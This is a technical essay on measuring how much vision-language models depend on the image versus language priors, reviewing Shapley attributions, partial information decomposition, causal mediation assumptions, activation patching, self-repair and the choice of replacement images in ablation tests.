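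A toy example shows how the share can get so high. Suppose a question has three words, all of which the model needs, and the photograph has three patches, any one of which shows the colour. The score is 1 if the model has all three words and at least one patch, and 0 otherwise. A patch raises the score to 1 only if all the words have joined before any patch, which happens in 1 in 20 of the possible orders. The text therefore gets 95% of the credit and the image 5%, although the model can't answer without the image. If the whole question and the whole photograph are the two players, each gets 50%.

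Parcalabescu and Frank match the number of patches to the length of the text to make the division fair, but this doesn't help in the toy example, where the numbers are already equal. The image loses credit there because its patches can substitute for one another. Patches in real photographs often can too. Lan and colleagues found that deleting three quarters of the image tokens barely affected some models. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) describes a related problem, which is that a modality with many features can accumulate a large share of the credit from many tiny values. The paper therefore also reports the average per feature, which helps with unequal numbers but not with interchangeable patches.

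Taking absolute values also means that two patches that push the answer equally hard in opposite directions raise the image's share without changing the output. The shares no longer satisfy efficiency or linearity, so the axioms that justify Shapley values don't justify the final percentage.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, has separate terms for information that either source could supply alone and information that only the two together supply, so shared credit doesn't have to be split between the sources. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, use the example of two letters in the mail. If one contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, neither reveals the message alone, and the information is synergistic.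 If both contain the same plain message, the information is redundant.

Write R for redundant information, S for synergy, and U_I and U_Q for the information unique to the image and the question. Then

- I(image, question; answer) = R + U_I + U_Q + S
- I(image; answer) = R + U_I
- I(question; answer) = R + U_Q

where I is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the answer. Subtracting the last line from the first gives U_I + S, which is what the image adds once the question is known. This is the average of the contrast score, provided that the no-image run gives the true image-free probabilities. So the decomposition takes a familiar quantity and divides it into what the image could supply alone and what it supplies only with the question.

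Three equations can't determine four unknowns, so researchers need another rule. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, adopted one from Bertschinger and colleagues and built estimators for large datasets. The rule keeps each source's statistical relationship to the answer fixed but lets the pairing of the sources vary. Synergy is the information about the answer that the two sources carry together in the real data, minus the least they could carry under any such pairing.

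Suppose two sources each supply one random bit. If the answer is 1 when exactly one bit is 1, neither bit alone gives any information about the answer, and the synergy is 1 bit. If the answer is 1 only when both bits are 1, the synergy is 0.5 bits, the redundancy is 0.31 bits, and neither source has unique information.

### Two applications that seem to disagree

In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) applied Liang and colleagues' estimator to 26 open models and four multiple-choice datasets. To get answers based on one modality alone, they replaced the other modality's input vectors with random noise that had the same average and spread. Redundancy and vision-unique information were consistently small, which is unsurprising because a photograph without a question rarely indicates which option is correct.

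Across models, synergy correlated with accuracy at 0.75 on MMBench and 0.74 on POPE, but only at 0.36 on Reefknot (relations between objects) and 0.43 on PMC-VQA (medical images). As a check, Xiu and colleagues removed the images and found that models with more synergy lost more accuracy, with correlations of 0.81 on MMBench and 0.74 on POPE. This support is weaker than it seems because, when vision-unique information is near zero, synergy is nearly everything the image adds, so the check compares two measurements of almost the same thing.

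Low synergy also doesn't mean that a model ignored the image. In one example, models had to identify Massachusetts on a map. Gemma 3 strongly favoured "Vermont" when given only the text, but answered correctly when it also had the map. Xiu and colleagues credit it with no synergy here and describe the image as overriding a mistaken prior. The corrected answer is still very strong evidence that the model relied on the image.

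The figures for single examples need caution anyway. On a four-option question about a car and a window, the four parts for Gemma 3 add up to 2.44, although the average information about a choice among four options can't exceed 2 bits. Its vision-unique part is 0.57, even though the model gave each option 25% when it had only the image.

*How Vision Becomes Language* (Wu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) applies the decomposition at each layer of two LLaVA models and reports that language-unique information, rather than synergy, makes up about 82% of the total at the last layer. This figure cannot be taken as a measure of the language prior, because the language source is the average internal vector at the question's positions in that same layer, and by then those positions may have absorbed information from the image. Wu and colleagues themselves conclude that the network translates visual evidence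 into language representations. Xiu and colleagues use the vectors that enter the language model, so visual information that they count as synergy could count as language-unique for Wu and colleagues.

Wu and colleagues' synergy figures are also inconsistent. Synergy is below 2% in the abstract, but 2.5–11% across six tasks when calculated from the detailed results for LLaVA-1.5. The total information averages 22 bits, enough to pick one of about four million equally likely answers. Wu and colleagues call their estimates a proxy rather than an exact decomposition, which seems right.

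### Competing definitions of redundancy

The two studies also use different rules for redundancy. Wu and colleagues use Williams and Beer's original rule, which has a well-known flaw. Suppose the question determines whether the answer mentions a banana or an apple, the photograph determines whether it says green or yellow, and the two are independent. Each source seems to supply one unique bit, and Bertschinger and colleagues' rule gives that result. The original rule instead gives one bit of redundancy, one bit of synergy and no unique information.

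Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and no consensus on the best. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) gives a single distribution for which some rules treat all of a source's information as redundant, others none of it, and one rule makes the redundancy negative. A better rule can't fix everything, either. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove that three natural requirements conflict:

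- No part is negative.
- Relabelling the values of a variable changes nothing.
- Redundant information about a two-part answer equals that about one part plus that about the other once the first is known.

Anyone who only wants to know what the image adds can use the sum U_I + S, which doesn't depend on the redundancy rule because ordinary mutual information determines it. The rule affects only how much of that sum counts as synergy.

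### When the image and the prior agree

In this example, the image is a photograph of ripe bananas, and the score is the lead of "yellow" over "green". The table shows three possible models, each with a final score of 3.

| | Question path only | Mediated path only | Both | Loss without the image | Shapley value of mediated path | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either path is enough | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | −3 |
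| Image ignored | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both paths needed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | +3 |

The first two models have the same loss without the image but different Shapley values, which is the best argument for using the Shapley value. But the Shapley value is 1.5 both when either path is enough on its own and when neither is, and only the interaction distinguishes these cases. MM-SHAP's percentages have the same problem.

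The improvement depends on a run that is hard to do with current models because they have no separate branches. Masking the word "bananas" removes both of its effects, so the result doesn't isolate the mediated path. Partly masked inputs also differ from ordinary ones, which affects every score here.

Information decomposition counts agreement between image and question as redundancy. *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (2026) uses redundancy to make models more robust when one input is unclear. But redundancy in a dataset doesn't show that a model used the image. Questions about bananas usually come with photographs of bananas, so the photographs predict a model's answer of "yellow" even if the model never used them. Xiu and colleagues' single-modality runs avoid this problem in principle, but replacing the question with noise leaves the model with little information about what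 to answer.

### Reporting the interaction separately

Shapley values split the interaction equally because of the symmetry axiom, but a tester may have no reason to treat the inputs symmetrically. A hospital that wants to know whether a scan affected a report always has the question, so the relevant comparison adds the scan last. Averaging in the opposite order includes a case that never occurs, in which the model has the scan but no question. Shapley values make more sense when the inputs have no natural order, as with the sound and pictures of a video.

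Reporting the interactions between inputs separately is more informative than only dividing the credit among them. *Lluna* (2026) computes exact Shapley values for a model that receives audio, video and subtitles, which is feasible because three inputs have only eight subsets. On one task, the subtitles helped the model use the other inputs, as their interactions with audio and with video were each about +0.029 nats. Their average value alone, −0.007 nats, would have made them look useless. *MSCR* (2026) uses InterSHAP, a related score that measures the share of a model's behaviour due to interactions between modalities.

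The interaction still depends on the scale. If the question and the image each add 1 to the logit lead of "yellow" over "green", and together add 2, the interaction is zero in logits. In probabilities, "yellow" gets 0.50 with neither, 0.73 with either alone and 0.88 with both, so the interaction is −0.08. A tester has to choose the scale before interpreting the sign.

*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) measures the interaction between each image patch and each piece of text, averaged over random groups of the other inputs. This can show where image and question act together. In one example, a model was asked the colour of a bottle's white top and answered "orange". The question had strong positive interactions with colourful objects elsewhere in the refrigerator, so the model had combined the question with the wrong part of the image.

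## What must be assumed for the split to hold

To divide an effect between two routes, a researcher needs to know what would happen if one route carried what it would carry with the photograph and the other carried what it would carry without it. This combination never occurs in ordinary use. Medical statisticians can't produce it, so they infer its outcome from assumptions, and some researchers studying vision-language models have copied those assumptions along with the formulas. Most of the assumptions are unnecessary for studying a network, but there are other problems, which come mainly from deciding what counts as a route.

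### The outcome no patient can show

*A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis* (Imai, Keele and Tingley, 2010) uses a trial with 1,801 unemployed workers. Some were offered workshops on looking for a job and the rest got a booklet. The workshops may have reduced depression (Y) by making workers more confident, so confidence is the mediator (M). Let x be the workshops and x* the booklet. The indirect effect depends on Y(x, M(x*)), the level of depression a worker would have after attending the workshops but with the confidence they would have had after reading the booklet. This can't be observed for any worker, because the trial only shows Y(x, M(x)) for those who attended and Y(x*, M(x*)) for those who got the booklet.

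Statisticians usually justify the split with four assumptions from Pearl's work, which *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) states in symbols. In the table, X is the treatment a person received, C is what the researchers recorded about that person beforehand, and ⊥ means "is independent of".

| Assumption | In symbols | What could violate it in the job trial |
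|---|---|---|
| No hidden common cause of treatment and outcome | Y(x, m) ⊥ X, given C | Cheerful workers choose the workshops |
| No hidden common cause of treatment and mediator | M(x) ⊥ X, given C | Confident workers choose the workshops |
| No hidden common cause of mediator and outcome | Y(x, m) ⊥ M, given X and C | A supportive family raises both confidence and mood |
| Cross-world independence | Y(x, m) ⊥ M(x*), given C | Workers who would be confident with only the booklet also benefit most from the workshops in other ways |

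Random assignment satisfies the first two assumptions, because a coin toss doesn't depend on anyone's mood or confidence, but it doesn't guarantee the third, because the workers' confidence wasn't randomly assigned. Imai and colleagues therefore calculate how badly the third assumption would have to fail to overturn a result. They estimate that, among workers who attended, the workshops lowered depression by 0.014 points on a scale from 1 to 5 through their effect on confidence. A correlation of −0.165 between the unmeasured influences on confidence and those on depression would reduce this estimate to zero.

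Cross-world independence is harder still to check, because even a trial that assigned the mediator couldn't test it. Suppose one trial finds that half of all patients take aspirin when they don't get a drug, and that nobody recovers without the drug. A second trial assigns both the drug and aspirin, and finds that the drug cures half of the patients who take it with aspirin and none who take it alone. These results don't determine how many would recover if everyone got the drug but kept the aspirin habits they had without it. The answer is 50% if the habitual aspirin takers are exactly the patients for whom the combination works, and zero if they are exactly the other half. Cross-world independence assumes that taking aspirin without the drug is unrelated to being cured by the combination, which gives 25%. Both trials would have the same results in all three cases, so making them larger wouldn't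 help.

*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) gives a formula for the range of direct effects that such data allow, which here is exactly 0 to 50%. The paper also describes how the assumption could fail even when the other assumptions seem to hold. For example, a gene could make people walk slowly if they don't have knee surgery and scar badly if they do. Without surgery, the gene affects quality of life only by slowing people down, and with surgery it no longer affects how fast they walk. It therefore isn't a hidden common cause of walking speed and quality of life within either group. But it connects how fast a person would walk without surgery to the quality of life the same person would have with surgery. Robins and Greenland concluded that checking for such connections would require a crossover trial without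 carryover effects, in which researchers observe a person with the treatment, restore everything to how it was before, and observe the same person without the treatment.

### Running both conditions in a network

This trial is easy to run on a finished network because the weights don't change between runs. For the photograph of green bananas, the mediator could be the vectors at chosen positions after layer 15. A researcher runs the model without the photograph and saves those vectors, then runs it with the photograph and replaces the vectors at the same positions with the saved ones. The researcher can then observe Y(x, M(x*)) directly instead of estimating it.

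None of the four assumptions is needed for this result. Three of them rule out hidden causes of the treatment or the mediator, and here the researcher sets both. The fourth, cross-world independence, is about traits that vary together from person to person. With one photograph, one question and fixed weights, nothing varies, so M(x*) is a fixed list of numbers and Y(x, M(x*)) is a single number. To get an average over a thousand photographs, the researcher repeats the runs for each photograph. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes neural networks as complete causal graphs because they fully explain how an input becomes an output.

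This requires access to the model's internal states, so with a closed model a tester can usually measure only the total effect of changing an input. The table also omits a condition from Imai and colleagues, that every value of the mediator must be possible under each treatment. A run that starts with a photograph and continues with vectors from a run without one may give the later layers inputs unlike any they have processed before. The run still produces a definite answer, but it may be a poor guide to how the model normally works.

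### When one variable needs two values

Some questions are about a path rather than a single mediator. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, give the example of AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia, which patients treat with antibiotics. The drug, the pneumonia and the antibiotics all affect survival directly. Suppose a researcher wants the effect of AZT on survival with antibiotic use kept at the level it would have had without AZT. The calculation then has to use the pneumonia the patient gets with AZT for its direct effect on survival, but the pneumonia the patient would have had without AZT for its effect on antibiotic use.

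Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, because it must take different values on different paths. They prove that when one is present, experiments that set variables to chosen values cannot, in general, identify the effect. The same question about painkillers can be answered, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

In the banana question, the vector at the word "bananas" plays the role of pneumonia. It can make "yellow" likely by association, and it can also help determine which image patches the model uses. To measure the association alone, a researcher has to send the real vector to some later components and a substitute to others. This is impossible with a patient's pneumonia, but it is possible in a network because each component can be given its own copy of the vector. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) describes interventions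 of this kind, which act on paths instead of whole components. A recanting witness therefore doesn't prevent the calculation, but the researcher still has to decide which later components count as "association".

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, argue that recanting witnesses cause trouble in every transformer, the type of network that these models use. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, so information can always bypass the component that a researcher patches. The effect of the component can then depend on what the bypass carries. When it does, patching in opposite directions gives different indirect effects, and the difference is the interaction:

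Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*)) + Y(x*, M(x*))

In language models, the two directions of patching sometimes ranked attention heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996 on a task where the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On a task with less similar prompts, the correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction can't exceed the product of how far the change of input moves the component, how far it moves the bypass, and how sharply the rest of the network curves. Removing a whole photograph presumably moves both the component and the bypass much further than recolouring some bananas, so the direction of patching probably matters more there.

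This is a good reason to report the interaction, but it isn't a failure of identification, because all four terms are outputs that a researcher can produce. Two researchers who patch in opposite directions can disagree about which heads matter and both be right about the effect they measured.

### Looking for the question's own path

Niu and colleagues could separate the question's direct path because they built a branch for it. In most current models, attention reaches only earlier positions, and the photograph usually comes before the question, so the vectors at the image positions don't depend on the question. Anything that depends on both the question and the photograph, which Niu and colleagues called K, has to form at the question's positions or later. The association between "bananas" and "yellow" has to pass through the same positions, so a researcher who overwrites them to block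 K will usually block the association too.

A direct path can still be defined as a set of connections. At the first layer, the connection from "bananas" to the last position carries only the question, but by the second layer the vector at "bananas" may already contain information from the photograph. A direct path could mean any path that avoids the image positions. Measuring its effect then requires cutting all connections from those positions, which amounts to running the model without the photograph and gives the simple contrast score again. It could instead mean only the connections that go straight from the question to the last position. The two definitions can give very different language effects for the same answer, and the network's structure provides no basis for choosing between them.

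### Text positions that carry the picture

Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, show how information from the image moves to the text positions. They blurred, darkened or added noise to photographs and kept the questions that a model then got wrong. At one layer at a time, they replaced the states at the image positions with those from the clean photograph. In early layers, this often restored the right answer. Beyond a certain depth, it mostly stopped working, while restoring the states at the text positions worked increasingly well. They found such a limit in all seven models they tested, which had 7 to 24 billion parameters.

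Around the limit there can be a band of layers where restoring either the image positions or the text positions is usually enough to recover the answer. Damaging only one set in that band tends to leave the answer intact, so an ablation study could wrongly conclude that neither set matters. Bhutani and colleagues also point out that restoring the text positions in a damaged run produces exactly the same mixture of states as damaging the image positions in a clean run. Reporting the two results as separate evidence therefore counts one experiment twice.

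The limit depends on the model much more than on the kind of damage. On MMBench, the limits for blur, noise and low light were never more than 1.44 layers apart within a model. The limit can also depend on the question set. Gemma 4 12B, which has no vision encoder, reached its limit about four layers later on MMBench than on GQA, another set of visual questions. A researcher can't find the limit by checking where the information is readable. In the five models Bhutani and colleagues tested for this, simple classifiers could still read the answer from the internal states past the layer where restoring the image tokens stopped working.

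Past the limit, the text route that Cheng and colleagues turn down may be carrying mostly the photograph. A researcher could correct for this by running the model again without the photograph and dividing the text route's output into two parts:

O_txt(photo) = O_txt(no photo) + [O_txt(photo) − O_txt(no photo)]

Only the first part could be the language prior, because the part in brackets comes from the photograph, even though it reaches the head through the text.

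### Words the model has already written

The words of an answer also carry visual information. Suppose a model writes "The bananas are green and unripe." To score "unripe", testers usually give both runs the same earlier words and compute

log p(unripe | photo, "The bananas are green and") − log p(unripe | no photo, "The bananas are green and").

If the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.78, the score is only about 0.03, which probably understates how much the photograph mattered. Without the photograph, the model would probably have written "The bananas are yellow and", after which "unripe" might have a probability of only 0.02. The total effect of the photograph on this word is then ln(0.80/0.02), or 3.69, of which 3.66 came through the word "green".

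The earlier words are a mediator between the photograph and the word being scored. Giving the same earlier words to the runs with and without the photograph holds that mediator fixed, so the usual score is a direct effect, with the mediator at the value it has when the photograph is present. This is harmless for a whole sentence, because the word scores add up to the sentence's contrast score, and the score for "green" already includes the photograph's effect on that word. It is misleading when testers use a single word's score to decide whether that word rests on the photograph.

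Errors carry over to later words in the same way. If a model invents a fork and then describes a napkin beside it, the words about the napkin may also score near zero. A low score doesn't show whether a word follows from something the model read correctly or from something it invented. To find out, the tester has to trace the word back to the earlier claim and score that claim too.

The indirect part is easy to measure. The tester has the model begin an answer without the photograph, then continue from those words once with the photograph and once without it. The tester only needs a way to supply the start of an answer, not access to internal vectors. If the model picks its words at random, each draw is normally independent of earlier draws, so even cross-world independence holds by construction.

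### Components that compensate

When a researcher removes a component, later components may make up for some of the loss, which is called self-repair. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) credits several studies from 2023 and 2024 with discovering it in attention layers, and reports a related form of correction between layers when nothing has been removed.

Suppose one attention head adds 2 to the lead of "green" over "yellow". A later head normally adds nothing, but adds 1.5 when a researcher removes the first. Ordinary ablation therefore shows a loss of only 0.5, but the loss is 2 if the researcher also holds the later head at its normal output. The 0.5 is the right figure for deciding whether to delete the head to save computation, but it understates the 2 that the head contributed to the original answer.

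In GPT-2 small, for example, researchers identified a well-studied circuit of 26 attention heads that works out which person in a sentence receives something. Some are backup heads, which seem unimportant until the main heads are removed and then take over their function. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of these 26 heads with outputs from a different prompt lowered the right name's lead by 4.7, while replacing those of all 144 of the model's heads lowered it by only 3.7. Adding up the effects of single heads would not predict either figure well.

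There is some disagreement about whether self-repair is a reaction to damage, as the name suggests. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the capacity is always there, with a later component responding to the amount of an earlier component's output in every run. Zeroing or averaging that output would then just change the amount. If that is right, the amount of compensation depends partly on which replacement the researcher chose. Image models seem to have the same property. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing a block of a vision model with making changes of the same size that are unrelated to what the block computed. The compensation depended on the block's content, not just on the size of the disturbance.

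Self-repair could therefore make a model look less dependent on its visual components than it is. The group ablations by Lietzow and colleagues partly address this because they can remove the backups along with the main heads, but only if the researcher has already found the backups.

### Training lies outside the experiment

Removing a photograph shows what a model answers without it, but not why. The claim that a model answered "yellow" because it had read about many yellow bananas is about training, and testing it requires a model with different training. VQA-CP came closer to such a test because its designers controlled which answers were common in the training data. Ma and colleagues also came closer when they trained a model further on true sentences about rare things. For a finished model, the prior is only a summary of what it does when the image is missing.

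The distinction also affects what counts as "spurious". *CausalPrune* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the colour of a red car on a beach. It argues that attention-based methods overrate the beach because cars and beaches often appear together in training data, and that a causal score avoids this. A causal score does avoid it if the beach has no effect on the answer. But training may have left the model with weights that use the beach. Removing the beach would then change the answer, and even a perfectly measured causal effect would be large. The beach would be a cause of the answer despite being irrelevant to the car's colour. No method for removing confounding can correct this, because grounding requires dependence on the relevant evidence, while a causal effect includes dependence on anything, relevant or not.

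### A proof and a disclaimer

CausalPrune makes a model faster by deleting image tokens that matter little. LLaVA-1.5 7B kept 99.7% of its average performance on ten benchmarks with 128 of its 576 image tokens. Zheng and colleagues also offer a proof that a token's natural direct and indirect effects can be calculated from ordinary runs, without interventions, if cross-world independence holds. They argue that this assumption holds because the question's tokens block every hidden connection and the noise terms in their equations are independent.

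Across photographs, cross-world independence will generally fail, even with the question held fixed. All the patches of a photograph share causes such as the lighting, and patches other than the masked one also affect the answer. At dusk, for example, the patches around a banana are dark, which can affect both the internal state that the banana's token would have if it were masked and the answer the model would give for any particular state. For a single photograph, independence holds trivially, but there the researcher can simply mask the token and run the model.

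The formulas also require the average output when a token is present but the mediator has the value it takes when the token is masked. In ordinary runs of a fixed model on a given photograph and question, this combination doesn't occur unless masking leaves the mediator unchanged. The condition that Imai and colleagues add about possible values requires such combinations to occur. When they don't, the calculation requires the kind of intervention that Zheng and colleagues want to avoid.

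They also conclude that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect under cross-world independence. Pearl's patient, who recovers only with both the drug and aspirin, is a counterexample. Independence holds because nothing about this one patient is random, but the natural direct and indirect effects are both 0 while the total effect is 1. The effects add up only if there is no interaction, which is a different assumption.

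These errors do little harm to the pruning method, because it uses neither formula. It multiplies how sensitive the output is to a token's state by an estimate of how much that state changes when the token is masked. In a test on LLaVA-1.5, leaving out the mediation step lowered the average score only from 63.2 to 63.0.

The paper on SAFE, a method for checking whether an image supports a model's claims, takes the opposite position and explicitly disclaims formal identification. That position is easier to defend. Researchers who can rerun a model can find out what a specified change did to its output without an identification theorem, but they need an argument for calling that change "the prior" or "the visual evidence".

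Some disputes are about assumptions, such as whether the question blocks hidden connections and whether the effects add up. A proof, a counterexample or another run can settle these. Others are about the choice of variables, such as whether the vector at "bananas" belongs to the text or the picture, whether to hold earlier words fixed, and whether to let later heads compensate. More data won't settle these, because each choice defines a different effect. CausalPrune, for example, defines the mediator in two ways. In the main text it is the states of all the *other* tokens at a given layer, and in the appendix it is the token's own state. If a banana patch affects the answer only because the word "bananas" picked up the patch's colour before that layer, the effect is entirely indirect by the first definition and entirely direct by the second.

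## What to put in place of the image

Any measurement of an image's effect compares a run with the image to a run with a replacement, and the choice of replacement determines what the comparison measures. Replacing a photograph of green bananas with a grey rectangle measures the effect of seeing that photograph rather than a grey rectangle. Replacing it with a photograph of ripe bananas on the same table mainly measures the effect of the bananas' colour. A model can easily pass one of these tests and fail the other.

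Researchers use seven main kinds of replacement. The last column of the table is partly guesswork, because developers rarely publish their training data in full.

| Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves | Did the model meet it in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image | The picture and its image tokens | The question, which may mention a picture | Plain text often, questions about a missing picture rarely |
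| Grey or blank image | All content | Image tokens, and so the sign that a picture exists | Rarely |
| Random noise | All content | Image tokens with unnatural patterns | Almost never |
| Scrambled patches | The arrangement of the scene | Colours, textures and any object smaller than a patch | Almost never |
| Another question's image | Everything specific to this picture | An ordinary picture | The picture often, the mismatch rarely |
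| Similar image with a different answer | The details that decide the answer | The kind of scene | Often |
| Edit of one attribute | That attribute | The rest of the picture, plus traces of editing | The object often, a blue version of it rarely |

### A blank image is not an average

The contrast score measures information only if its second run gives the true image-free probability,

p(a | q) = Σ p(I | q) p(a | I, q),

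where the sum runs over all the images I that people might attach to the question q. A grey rectangle is a single image. Running the model on it gives one term of this sum, and that term has almost no weight, because hardly anyone asks what colour the bananas in a grey rectangle are.

In the earlier example, the model gave "green" a probability of 0.60 with the photograph of green bananas and 0.05 without it. Suppose it gives "green" an average probability of 0.15 over all plausible photographs of bananas, and 0.01 with a grey image, because it then mostly answers "grey". For the same photograph, question and model, the contrast score is then ln(0.60/0.15) = 1.39 against the average, 2.48 against no image and 4.09 against the grey image.

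A tester can estimate the average by running the question with many plausible photographs and averaging the probabilities. Photographs drawn at random from a large dataset won't work, because most of them won't show bananas. Random draws give a closer estimate when the dataset is narrow, such as one of only chest X-rays. Even then, someone has to decide which images count as plausible. Photographs from supermarkets, for example, would show a different mix of green and yellow bananas than photographs from plantations.

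The average isn't always the right comparison, either. If a hospital wants to know what the model does when a scan fails to upload, it should leave the scan out.

### A grey road and no road

De Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of replacement can matter in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*. They asked models to steer a simulated car from top-down pictures of the road by choosing one of five actions: stop, slow, straight, left or right. Each of 144 frames came in eight versions: the real frame, the same frame again, a grey image, random pixels, another frame from the same scenario, a frame from a different scenario, no image, and a mirror image.

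SmolVLM, a small open model, kept its action on 90.3% of frames when a grey image replaced the original, but on only 9.7% when the image was absent. A tester who used only the grey image would conclude that the model ignores the road, while one who only removed the image would conclude that it depends heavily on the road. De Curtò and colleagues conclude that the presence of an image affects this model far more than the image's content does.

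That is probably right, but the figures are weaker evidence than they seem. They add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the model used two actions on real frames, always took the common one for a grey image and always took the rare one for no image. This explanation fits a separate test of different prompts, in which SmolVLM used only two actions and chose one of them 89% of the time. A model that nearly always takes the same action will seem unaffected by any replacement that triggers that action. SmolVLM's apparent dependence on the image also varied with the prompt's wording. With a minimal prompt, the grey image changed 53% of its actions instead of 11%.

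MiniCPM-V-4.5 shows the opposite problem. It chose "slow" on 142 of the 144 real frames and "stop" every time it got a grey image, random pixels or no image. By the grey-image test, its dependence on the image is as high as it can be. Yet when it got a frame from a different scenario, it chose the same action 98.6% of the time, so it distinguishes roads from non-roads but its action hardly depends on which road scene it gets.

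Qwen2.5-VL-72B also stopped on every grey, random and missing image, but on real frames its actions followed the distance to the car ahead. The median distance was 5 metres when it stopped, 27 when it slowed and 33 when it went left. Replacing the real frames with grey ones left its action unchanged in 39.6% of cases only because it had stopped on 39.6% of the real frames. Stopping is sensible when a driver can't see anything, but it isn't what the model would do on an average road, so we learn little about its prior from the grey run.

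The mirror image exposed a fault that none of the other replacements did. Flipping the road left to right should change the answer "left" to "right". Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose "left" on 50 real frames but never switched to "right" on the flipped versions, apparently because it used "left" to mean only that the road was clear.

### The noise floor

Some differences between runs are random. Models on remote servers can give different answers to the same input even at temperature 0, the setting that is supposed to make them always pick the most likely word. De Curtò and colleagues therefore sent each real frame twice and measured how often a model's two answers differed, which they call its noise floor.

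The noise floor was 0 for MiniCPM-V-4.5 and 0.021 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, but 0.792 for a hosted model called Kimi-K3. In other words, Kimi-K3 repeated its own action on only 21% of identical frames. A grey image changed its action on 77.1% of frames, which looks like strong dependence until the noise floor is subtracted and the result is −2.1 points. De Curtò and colleagues classify the model as random with respect to the image. (They don't claim that it is random in general, since the output format they needed to get readable answers may have contributed.)

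The subtraction can't quite establish randomness. Suppose a model chooses "slow" or "stop" with equal probability on real frames and always chooses "stop" on grey ones. Two runs on real frames would disagree half the time, and so would a real run and a grey run, so the adjusted score would be zero even though the grey image clearly changed the model's behaviour. Kimi-K3 may be a milder case, because its mix of actions differed between conditions by much more than chance would explain. Its adjusted score was also unstable, at +0.160 in an earlier run of the whole test. With a model this noisy, a tester should repeat every condition many times and compare how often each action occurs.

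Unreadable answers can also be mistaken for an effect of the replacement image. One model gave answers that the software could not interpret for 54 of 144 grey frames, compared with 1 of 144 real frames. If each unreadable answer counts as a change, the grey image appears to have a large effect on this model, but it had no effect among the answers that the software could read.

### White and noisy images aren't neutral

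Blank and noisy images can affect a model's answers even though their pixels are, as testers often say, "uninformative". Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) show this in *Real Images, Worse Judgments* with a task that needs no picture. Five vision-language models rated about 2,100 English words for concreteness and a similar number for how easily they bring a picture to mind. Each word came with no image, a white image, random noise, another word's picture, or a matching picture from one of two collections. The target was the average human rating of the word, so the image should have made no difference.

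Whether a blank image is a fair substitute for a missing one depends on the model. On a scale from 1 to 7, noise cut Gemma 3's typical error on hard-to-picture words from 1.66 to 0.80 but raised its error on easily pictured words from 1.09 to 2.57. The simplest explanation is that noise lowered the ratings of all words, which reduced the error where ratings had been too high and increased it everywhere else. A white image changed the same two errors only to 1.61 and 1.21. In Qwen2.5-VL, the internal vectors at the last layer stayed close to those of the no-image run whether the image was white or noisy.

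The study's main finding is that matching pictures often made judgments worse. With a picture from ImageNet, Qwen2.5-VL's error on abstract words rose from 0.77 to 1.07, although its error on concrete words fell from 1.14 to 0.82. On abstract and hard-to-picture words, every model did better with no image or a white one than with either kind of matching picture. Fifty people who rated 500 of the words also gave higher ratings when they saw a picture, but their accuracy did not fall as broadly. A large contrast score on this task would indicate distraction, because more dependence on the image is better only when the image bears on the question.

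### Noise inside the network

Activation patching has the same problem, because it copies internal states between two runs and the researcher has to choose the input for the second. Early studies of text models added random numbers to the vectors of the key words. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares this with replacing the key words with similar ones, which keeps the altered prompt a normal sentence. The replacement also supplies a natural wrong answer, so the researcher can compute the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers.

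There are two main objections to noise. First, the network may process the noisy vectors in ways it never would in normal use, so a patch can restore the answer by repairing that damage, even if the patched component doesn't normally carry the information. Second, the results depend heavily on the amount of noise. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) reports that a model can still recover the right answer with slightly less noise than usual.

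*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) extended the word-replacement idea to pictures. Its method, NOTICE, uses semantic image pairs, which are photographs that differ in one concept, such as a puppy and a goat, each lying on grass. In BLIP, which Palit and colleagues had studied with noise, the pairs showed large effects in the middle layers, while noise showed them only in the last layers. Palit and colleagues' finding that the image matters only late in BLIP may therefore be partly due to the noise they used.

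The evidence for the pairs is decent but partly circular. One argument for them is that other research also finds middle layers important, but nobody knows independently which layers ought to matter in BLIP. The agreement between two ways of making pairs is more persuasive. When an image generator painted the new subject, verb or object into the original photograph, the pattern across layers looked much like the one from pairs of real photographs, even though the generator sometimes added faults such as extra fingers.

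Later work suggests that noise is acceptable for coarse questions. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced images with noise, black or white, then restored the states at every text position in every layer of Qwen3-VL-4B. On questions about relations between objects, the model recovered the right answer about 95% of the time with each replacement. On recognition questions, it recovered 82% with noise and 92% with black or white. The paper calls the results "robust" without addressing this difference. The result doesn't really contradict NOTICE, because none of the three replacements is a natural photograph and restoring every layer at once can't show which layer matters.

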